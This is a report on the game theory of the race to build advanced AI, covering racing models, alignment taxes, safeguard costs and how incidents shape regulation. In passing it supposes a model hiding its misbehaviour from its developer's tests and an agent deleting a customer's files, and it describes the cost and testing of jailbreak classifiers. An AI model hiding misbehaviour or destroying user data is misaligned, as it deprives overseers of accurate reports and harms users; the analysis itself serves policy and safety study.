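The same disagreement appears in popular arguments about the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post replies with a game in which winning is worth *W*, doom is worth −*D* and pausing together is worth 0. A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% only if doom is as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad. If the state expects its rival to race, however, Ash's conclusion that deterrence fails holds at every risk below 100%.

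Even then, fear may not help much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its safety will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake. If the loss from doom stays at 9 while the value of winning rises from 1 to 3, the risk threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

In a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cooperation is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan attributes the difference between the two models' results to timing. The RAND model covers states that have yet to decide whether to race, whereas Tan's assumes that the rival will accelerate. But much of the dispute is over whether the rival will accelerate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state which races makes its opponents more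 likely to do so. Tan makes an exception for cases where monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy. The leader can then put safety first, though a laggard that learns the leader is nearly finished may rush out an unsafe system.

The assumption that the winner takes everything also matters. If the follower could count on 40% of the prize, then with *D* at 10 neither state would want to move first until the prize justified the risk to both. If the follower could count on half, neither would ever want to move first. Rendall and colleagues cite an analyst who thinks countermeasures could blunt even a superintelligence's attack on a nuclear deterrent, which would leave the loser with some power. But governments act on what they believe about the prize, and Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

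In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which moving faster increases the risk. Three AI companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. In the model, when the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed a common rule that served their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

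Gan then separates the effect of shared harm from that of the prize. Profits that arrive a month later are worth 0.25% less, so a company that bore the whole hazard would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. One of three companies removes only its own third of the hazard by slowing down, so it would accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three lowered the hazard by at least three times as much, or 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay by the whole industry would lower it by 0.083, about eleven times that threshold. Shared harm alone therefore cannot explain such a fast race, and most of the pressure in the model comes from the fear of losing the prize.

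That conclusion partly reflects how Gan sets up the model. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest for the prize to match that figure. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Removing the contest before the shared harm closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but the contest accounts for only 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal. That average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

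Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before the accord. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

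### Racing at a negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that also choose how careful to be. Each divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

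In the model, a company that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the number of companies racing is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value even for the company that achieves it, but all the companies keep racing.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −6 to everyone. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with two companies, 15% with three and 20% with four. The winner's expected payoff is then 0.30 with two companies, −0.05 with three and −0.40 with four, so the critical number lies between two and three. With four companies, a loser's expected payoff is −1.20, far worse than the winner's. Each of the four would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each would rather do so first.

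Dziuda gives the same explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A company would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The article suggests this could be why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that bound everyone would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

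In the same model, if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. In Gan's analysis, however, when one company adopts the cautious pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less protection than a common rule would provide. A company would also have to show that it could not speed up again later, which is difficult when the same chips can be used for safety work or faster development.

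In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of companies. When there are few, the extra resources can make AGI safer because companies can use them to increase safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of companies, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few companies.

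### Why developers may match the least cautious

Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), uses a simpler model in which players choose only how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player uses. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can therefore loosen them to the rival's level and raise its chance of winning without adding any risk. As a result, all players end up with the same restrictions, even if some care far more about catastrophe than others.

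Tan's cancellation applies here too, but only to players that are more cautious than somebody else. A player that already has the loosest restrictions would add to the risk by loosening them further, so the catastrophe does count in its decision. Restraint can last if the added danger is large enough to deter the player that values winning most, and that player alone determines which levels of restriction can hold.

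Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness and the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from catastrophe. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formula. Each column heading shows the chance that one of two rivals wins if its technology is 10% stronger than the other's.

| Number of competitors | A 10% edge wins 57% of the time | A 10% edge wins 95% of the time |
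|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk, because it wins anyway. Risk is highest with two competitors, because with more, a slight loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide who wins. In the later model, by contrast, more companies make the race more dangerous. The results differ because each extra company in that model divides a fixed pool of resources, whereas players in Polborn's model can loosen restrictions without spending anything. If a stronger technology also costs money, as it does in AI, Polborn expects players with much less to gain from winning to hold back a little.

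The percentages in this example don't depend on how dangerous the technology is, as long as players perceive the danger accurately. If any given loosening becomes twice as risky, they loosen half as much, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same. Recognizing the greater difficulty therefore makes them much more cautious, but the outcome is no safer. If the danger doubles without their noticing, they loosen as much as before, and a 6.7% risk becomes 13.3%.

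These are the best outcomes possible in the model. Maximum recklessness by every player is also always an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by keeping its restrictions when its rivals have dropped all of theirs.

### What rivals know about one another

Developers also base their caution on how far ahead or behind they think they are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing this can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is the teams' "enmity", and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as disaster.

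The formulas in the report give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ at 2:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 10% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 5% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands is unwilling to sacrifice safety for a slightly better chance of winning. One that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. Teams that know they are almost level have the strongest reason to cut safety, because a small cut could decide the race. More information therefore makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. Armstrong and colleagues noted that this can change when enmity is low, as in the right-hand column.

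They hold enmity fixed, however, which rules out one way fear could slow the race. Enmity measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −9, enmity is only 0.1. Teams that come to see disaster as far worse than losing would move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. With both capabilities known, the risk would fall from 42% to 5%.

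Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, correct another assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. In their version luck plays a part, and a state whose performance is *k* against a rival's *k*′ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk}}{e^{mk}+e^{mk'}}$$

where *e* is the usual mathematical constant and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". If *m* is zero, performance makes no difference. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

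In the model's main example, with enmity at 0.9, letting states know each other's capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first, making openness more dangerous than secrecy, only when *m*, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Secrecy is always at least as dangerous as a situation where states don't know even their own capabilities, but AI companies that test their models constantly can hardly return to that ignorance.

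Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check the claim and believed it was far behind, so it rushed to build missiles of its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States sped up a programme it had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases do not test the model, because the researchers chose them to fit its categories and each has other plausible explanations.

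If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for example because both states run dangerous tests, each state controls less of the total risk and so gets less protection from its own caution. In the model, when neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, making the loser's safety count as much as the winner's cuts the safety each chooses by up to 45%. The added risk from haste can help deter states from rushing, but this deterrent is weaker when they share responsibility for the risk.

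Fudenberg and Koh found that knowing whether a rival has stopped can help firms stop together, if the news travels fast enough. Inspectors could therefore provide reassurance by confirming that a company had slowed down, without revealing how good its models were, since that information could start a sprint between close rivals.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

Polborn's players differ in how much they value winning but agree about the risk. Similar reasoning applies if they disagree about the risk. Suppose two developers value winning equally, but one thinks loosening restrictions by a given amount is half as dangerous as the other does. In the 6.7% example, the more optimistic developer loosens its restrictions until it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 6.7%. Its rival puts the chance at 13.3% but loosens its own restrictions just as far, because keeping them tighter would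 lower its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

This requires the optimist to be good enough to compete. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of a book about extinction risk, gives little reason to hope that the most reckless companies will be too incompetent to pose much of a threat. It cites headlines from July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense while a version of its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler. One company is weak evidence about how recklessness and ability are related in general, but this case shows that an embarrassing safety failure need not stop a developer from competing.

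A worried developer may even race harder than an optimist in order to keep the optimist from winning. Tan calls the added incentive the "saviour premium". If a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability π<sub>self</sub> and its rival's with probability π<sub>rival</sub>, and the winner takes everything, its gain from moving first is

$$L - F = \pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

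The last term grows with the cost of ruin. Suppose deployment costs 1, and a state thinks it has an 80% chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 70% chance. The state needs a prize of 1.25 to move first if ruin costs nothing, 0.63 if ruin costs 5, and no prize if ruin costs 10. So when a state thinks it is safer than its rival, a greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented their company as a safer alternative to someone else.

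If each rival believes it is the safer developer, at least one is wrong, but both still hurry. Their haste leaves less time for safety research, which makes each less likely to build the safe system that was supposed to justify going first. The premium on winning also depends on the winner being able to stop the rival from deploying a dangerous system later. If a company releases a safer model but can't prevent a less careful developer from releasing its own, it has added to the competition without removing the danger it feared.

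The premium depends on the difference between the two chances of safety, so it need not grow as alignment looks harder. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, at a rate that depends on how easy alignment is. Suppose a careful developer would do twice as much of this research as its rival:

| How alignment looks | Careful developer's chance of safety | Rival's chance of safety | Difference, in percentage points |
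|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 5 |
| Moderately hard | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25 |
| Very hard | 9.5% | 4.9% | 5 |

Developers have the strongest safety reason to race when alignment looks hard enough that a careless rival would fail but manageable for a careful developer. If alignment looks very hard, even a careful developer will probably fail, so winning offers little protection. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes an extreme version of this view, that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. A developer who believed that would have no safety reason to build one first.

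## How the size of the alignment tax changes competition

A developer that wants to be careful still has to consider what it would give up. If alignment reduces its system's performance by a third, the developer may decide that it can't accept the loss in a close race, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed.

### When skipping a safety measure pays

Suppose two equal developers are considering the same safety measure. As in the earlier games, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe costs both of them *C*, and each has an even chance of winning if both take the measure. Four more quantities matter:

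- The baseline risk, *r*, is the chance of catastrophe when both take the measure.
- The added risk, *d*, is what each developer adds to that chance by skipping it.
- The tax, *t*, is what the measure costs, as a percentage of performance, money or time.
- The pressure, *k*, is how many points of winning chance a developer gains for each point of tax that it avoids and its rival pays.

If both take the measure, each expects (1 − *r*)/2 − *rC*. A developer that skips it alone expects (1 − *r* − *d*)(1/2 + *kt*) − (*r* + *d*)*C*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that skipping pays if

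$$(1 - r - d)\,kt > d\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + C\right)$$

The left side is the extra chance of winning, discounted for the chance that a catastrophe spoils the win. The right side is the added risk of catastrophe multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy, which is the developer's even chance at the prize plus *C*.

Suppose *r* and *d* are both 5% and *C* is 6. Skipping the tax is then worthwhile only if it raises the developer's chance of winning by more than 36 percentage points. The developer therefore accepts a tax of up to about 12% if *k* is 3, or up to about 36% if *k* is 1. These numbers are illustrative, but the same tax can matter little in one race and be too large to accept in another.

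If each developer that skips adds separately to the risk, the limit on the tax is the same whether or not the rival skips, so both skip when the tax is above it. Neither gains an advantage, the risk of catastrophe rises from 5% to 15%, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 0.175 to −0.475. If the risk depended only on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model, a developer whose rival had skipped would skip too, however small the tax.

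A harder alignment problem could raise both *t*, which encourages skipping the measure, and *d*, which discourages it. With these numbers, a developer that thinks skipping would add more than about 6.8 points of risk takes the measure however large *t* is, because even certain victory would not be worth the danger. This requires the developer to recognize the added risk, which is easier to miss than the tax.

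### A tax paid alone and a tax paid by everyone

An alignment tax harms a developer's competitive position mostly when its rival doesn't bear the same tax. In the contest model that Jensen and colleagues use, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A developer that gives up 20% of its performance against an equal rival therefore falls from a 50% chance to 44%. If both give up 20%, each still has a 50% chance, though both have worse products than they might have had, and their customers may mind.

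A common rule doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. With *k* at 3 and a tax of 15%, a developer bound by the rule would still gain by secretly skipping the measure, and deterring it would take an expected penalty of about 8% of the prize. A rule also gives an advantage to any developer it doesn't cover. If a law makes two of three equal competitors give up 20% of their performance, the chance of winning falls from 33% to 31% for each of those two and rises to 38% for the exempt competitor.

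Anthropic's conduct in 2026 roughly fits this pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing. The company has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its October filing for a stock market listing to mean that it will not pace itself unless the whole industry does. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warns in the filing that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures.

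A company that accepts a small alignment tax on its own, but a large one only if other companies do too, is behaving as the inequality predicts. A company that simply preferred not to slow down would behave the same way, and we can't tell from the filing which explanation is right.

### Dividing computing power between safety and performance

In the inequality, a developer either takes a measure or skips it. Jensen and colleagues instead let developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to safety, and the exponent θ in their safety formula represents the size of the tax. When θ is 0, a stronger system is no harder to make safe, and when θ is 1, raising performance by 10% lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 9%.

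To see how a growing tax affects two evenly matched developers in the model, suppose each has a fixed 100 units of computing power. Safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and each developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. The factor *A*, which measures how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, is 10.

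| Size of the tax, θ | Share of computing power spent on safety | Chance that either causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 17% |

The developers respond to the larger tax by spending nearly four times as much on safety, but they still end up with over three times the risk. A rising safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a race is becoming safer, since safety may only have become more expensive.

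Cheaper chips can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder safety gets as systems improve (θ). Under the same square-root assumption, if both developers double what they spend on safety and on performance, the odds of safety rise when θ is below 1 and fall when it is above 1.

Jensen and colleagues also examine what happens when someone changes the gap between rivals. In their example, one developer is twice as good at turning computing power into performance, and a government or cloud provider can halve the price of computing power for either one. If θ is low, it is better to help the laggard. Both developers are willing to invest in safety anyway, but helping the leader would leave the laggard so far behind that it would start cutting corners on safety. If θ is fairly high, it is better to help the leader, which can then afford to spend more on safety. Helping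 the laggard does little good in this case because it narrows the gap and gives both developers more reason to cut corners. At the highest values of θ in the example, it is best to subsidize neither.

So a policy of keeping developers evenly matched might be wise if the alignment tax is small but reckless if it is large. The case for helping the laggard also assumes that either developer's system could cause a disaster. If only the winner's could, helping the leader is better unless θ is below −1, which would mean that stronger systems were much easier to make safe.

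Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer brings the risk close to zero whatever the tax, because its rival can hardly compete and the subsidized developer can turn its attention to safety. This requires that the developer wants performance only in order to win, which is doubtful for a company that also sells its models. They also found that subsidizing the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve does not reliably reduce the risk. It helps when the rival thinks safety is trivial and only the winner can cause a disaster, but it often increases the risk when the two developers disagree only modestly. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many test points, but did not prove them.

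### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Lowering *t*, the alignment tax on a given precaution, makes the race safer. Research that makes incautious development less dangerous also makes safety easier, but it doesn't necessarily make the race safer.

In the earlier example with two developers and *k* at 3, a tax of 10% is below their limit of 12%, so both adopt the measure and the risk of catastrophe stays at the baseline of 5%. If researchers then halve *d*, the danger of skipping the measure, from 5 points to 2.5, the limit falls to about 6% and both developers skip it. The improvement therefore doubles the risk of catastrophe to 10%.

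*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, models this effect more fully. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version makes both winning and a disaster more likely. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk, which gives states a reason to wait. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth minus the states' "enmity".

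In one example enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time the leader uses it. Below a risk of about 17% for the powerful version, both states always use the most powerful version they can. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can be content to wait until it catches up. Above about 20%, both can wait, and use only the weaker version if they draw level. Working through the model's probabilities gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, assuming that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available:

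| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, then use the weaker version if level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version, the laggard waits | 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most powerful version | 16% |
| 5% | Both use their most powerful version | 5% |

Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 15% quadruples the danger of the race. Even a cut to 5% leaves the race slightly more dangerous than it was at 25%. Below 15%, every further cut makes the race safer, because the states are already using the riskiest version they have.

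The greater the enmity between the two states, the sooner both become as reckless as they can be, and the more likely safety research is to reduce the total risk. If companies in a fierce race are already deploying the best systems they have, their situation resembles the bottom rows of the table, and this argument against safety research is much weaker. It applies better to systems that developers are still holding back.

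In the same model, the advice to keep rivals apart in capability does not always hold. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have some chance, the race can be safer if the laggard catches up, since it can then get the same performance from a version of its system that it understands. The danger comes from a laggard that is only moderately behind, because one with no hope of winning tends to wait and one that has drawn level can take some care.

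#### The evidence from cars

The best-known evidence that people respond to safety measures by taking more risk comes from driving. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protections. The economist Sam Peltzman examined the results in 1975 and concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023; see also Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Occupants were safer, but Peltzman argued that drivers took more risks and killed more people outside the car.

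Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's result with several studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced occupants' deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, found an intermediate effect, which they could not measure precisely but thought was large enough to make regulation noticeably less effective. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests had found some offsetting,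 but they used aggregate data, which can't show whether the people driving more dangerously were the ones in the safer cars.

Safer cars seem to encourage recklessness more among racing drivers, who compete with each other, than among ordinary drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

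The car evidence therefore fits a partial loss of the gains from safety better than a complete one, and it suggests that the loss is larger under competition. Unlike a racing driver, who risks his own life, an AI company that deploys a risky system puts much of the danger on other people, so it has less reason to stop adding risk once the gains from safety are gone.

#### Safer models, wider release

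Something like the first half of this story happened with Anthropic's models in 2026, when better safety measures led directly to wider deployment. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to a limited group of organisations that defend networks and critical software. In June, it judged that its new safeguards were robust enough and released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public at less than half the price.

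It is harder to say whether they also increased the total danger. If safeguards remove 95% of the danger from each user, the total still rises once there are more than 20 times as many users. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. These results are evidence about the danger per user, but nobody has published an estimate of the total.

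### What safeguards cost in 2025 and 2026

Figures for the tax exist only for a narrow range of safety measures. The clearest come from the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models to detect and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests.

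The successor adds only about 1% to computing costs. A probe that uses little compute checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that uses more. In a month of use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it resisted attacks better than the old one. The tax on this one measure therefore fell by more than nine-tenths in about a year.

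| Safeguard | Cost | Kind of tax |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of 2025 | 23.7% more computing power, 0.38% more harmless requests refused | Performance |
| Classifiers of 2026 | About 1% more computing power, 0.05% of harmless requests refused | Performance |
| Fable 5's safeguards at launch | A weaker model answers at some point in under 5% of sessions | Performance |
| Delaying Fable 5 for better biology safeguards | Weeks or months, which Anthropic chose not to spend | Time to deployment |

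The figure for Fable 5 can't be compared with the refusal rates in the rows above it, because it counts sessions, which may contain many requests, and includes requests that the company was right to block.

Fable 5 also shows a developer accepting one kind of alignment tax, a less useful model, to avoid another, a later release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in the first days, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. An update in August cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. A company in less of a hurry might have delayed the launch to spare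 its users these restrictions.

The table leaves out some costs. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their traffic with these models for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. Mowshowitz lists this rule among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with models that users disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown the rule caused. The table also excludes the development tax, which is the labour of building the safeguards. Attack testing for the new classifiers took over 1,700 hours, about one person's working year, and the rest of the labour is harder to count.

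Suppose one developer takes on such a tax alone and has to find the extra computing power within a fixed budget. In Jensen and colleagues' contest, with performance growing as the square root of computing power, a 23.7% increase in the cost of running its system lowers its chance of winning from 50% to about 47%. A 1% increase lowers it by about a tenth of a percentage point. But developers may skip a safety measure even when the tax is low. If skipping it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and *k* is 3, the developer in the earlier inequality stops using the measure at a tax of about 0.23%.

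These figures mostly measure the overhead of protecting a model against misuse. They don't show how much overhead alignment itself would add, especially for systems much stronger than today's. A filter that recognises requests about viruses relies on people knowing what a bad request looks like. If overseeing a stronger system required methods that nobody has invented yet, the filter's overhead would not help predict theirs. The low figures do show that some of the tax is small now, and that engineers can shrink it quickly when they know what they are building.

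### When safety sells

The tax can also be negative. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to fall below zero and give self-driving cars as an example, since customers are unlikely to buy a car that performs well but isn't safe. A developer that skipped a safety measure with a negative tax would lose customers and add to the risk, so competition would favour developers that adopted it.

Companies that buy AI models seem to want some kinds of safety, since misaligned behavior, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, also makes for a bad product. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that releases now needed tools that answer customers' concerns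 as well as a more intelligent model.

Askell and colleagues explain that markets reward safety if buyers can tell how safe a product is and are the ones who suffer when it fails. Buyers of AI can seldom judge a complex model, and much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people who never bought it. A company may therefore earn money by making its agent reliable but lose money on precautions against a catastrophe that no customer expects. The alignment tax would be negative for the reliability work and positive for the precautions, and a company's success at making its agent reliable would be little evidence that it was willing to take those precautions.

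Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top" is an attempt to make the market reward even precautions that customers don't ask for. One company adopts a responsible practice and makes its rivals want to copy it, which is different from racing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes create the same incentive.

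In the inequality, a good reputation offsets part of the tax. With *k* at 3 and a tax of 15%, skipping the measure would raise a developer's chance of winning by 45 percentage points. If a reputation for care offset 9 of those points, the developer would have barely enough reason to keep the measure. When rivals copy the practice, they take on the tax too, so it becomes shared without any law.

The evidence for this is mainly Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in it. He acknowledges that the method works best for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The method also depends on recruits and customers being able to see the practice and caring about it, and on rivals being able to copy it without giving up much. Publishing a risk report meets these conditions, but giving up months of progress hardly does, and Amodei wants legislation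 for that. Anthropic's stock market filing indicates how large that tax might be. Mowshowitz reads it as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants speed limits to prevent in its full form.

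## How visible safety failures change regulation and competition

Laws that slow a whole industry often follow an accident. Racing is most dangerous if alignment is hard, but in that case early failures might also alarm governments and companies while there is still time to slow the race. That would require several steps to happen in sequence, and any of them could fail.

### From an incident to a rule

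1. People outside the company find out about the incident.
2. They blame it on a problem that every developer has, instead of on one company's carelessness.
3. Their estimate of the danger rises by enough to change what they want done.
4. Governments adopt rules, or developers reach an agreement.
5. The rules or the agreement change what a developer gains by racing.

Even if each step had a 70% chance of following the previous one, an incident would complete the chain only about one time in six.

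Whether outsiders learn of a safety failure depends largely on where it happens. A company that catches a model misbehaving in its own test environment can keep it private, and if a model hides its misbehaviour well, the company itself may not notice. If alignment is hard, there could therefore be few visible failures until a late one that is too big to conceal.

The second step, blame, governs how much people learn. Suppose observers think there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. In their view a careless company has a 60% chance of a serious incident whether alignment is hard or easy, while a careful one has a 40% chance if it is hard and 5% if it is easy. Let *c* be the probability, before anything went wrong, that the company was careless. An incident then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by

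$$\frac{0.6c + 0.4(1-c)}{0.6c + 0.05(1-c)}$$

If *c* is 20%, the observers' estimate rises from 40% to 65%. If *c* is 80%, it rises only to 43%, because carelessness already explains the incident. If a second company then has an incident, and observers had thought that company only 20% likely to be careless, their estimate rises from 43% to 68%.

A change in belief may not change anyone's behaviour. In the two-developer game described earlier, both developers can keep racing even when perceived risk rises from 5% to 9%. An incident that engineers contain quickly may even reassure people. Legislators may not act until the alarm has faded, or may settle for voluntary promises, especially if companies persuade them that rules would give a foreign rival the lead.

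The last step needs a rule that makes racing less profitable. At a perceived risk of 5% in that game, a developer whose rival pauses gains 0.27 of the prize by racing. An expected penalty above that amount would make joint restraint stable, and one above 0.375 would make both developers pause whatever each expected the other to do. At a perceived risk of 15%, joint restraint is stable without any penalty, and a penalty above 0.125 is enough to stop both from racing. A frightening incident that raises perceived risk therefore reduces the penalty a law needs. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, though, fines must be twice as large. A promise with no penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged, although it may make each developer more confident that the other will hold back.

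Incidents can also speed up a race. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers has shown that it is powerful as well as dangerous, and a government that sees this may want such a system for itself.

### Nuclear power and aviation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and nobody died, but a presidential commission criticised the attitudes of the industry and its regulator as well as the plant's conduct. The regulator issued no new operating licences until 1980 and demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. Before the end of 1979 the utilities founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when a failure at any plant threatened all of them.

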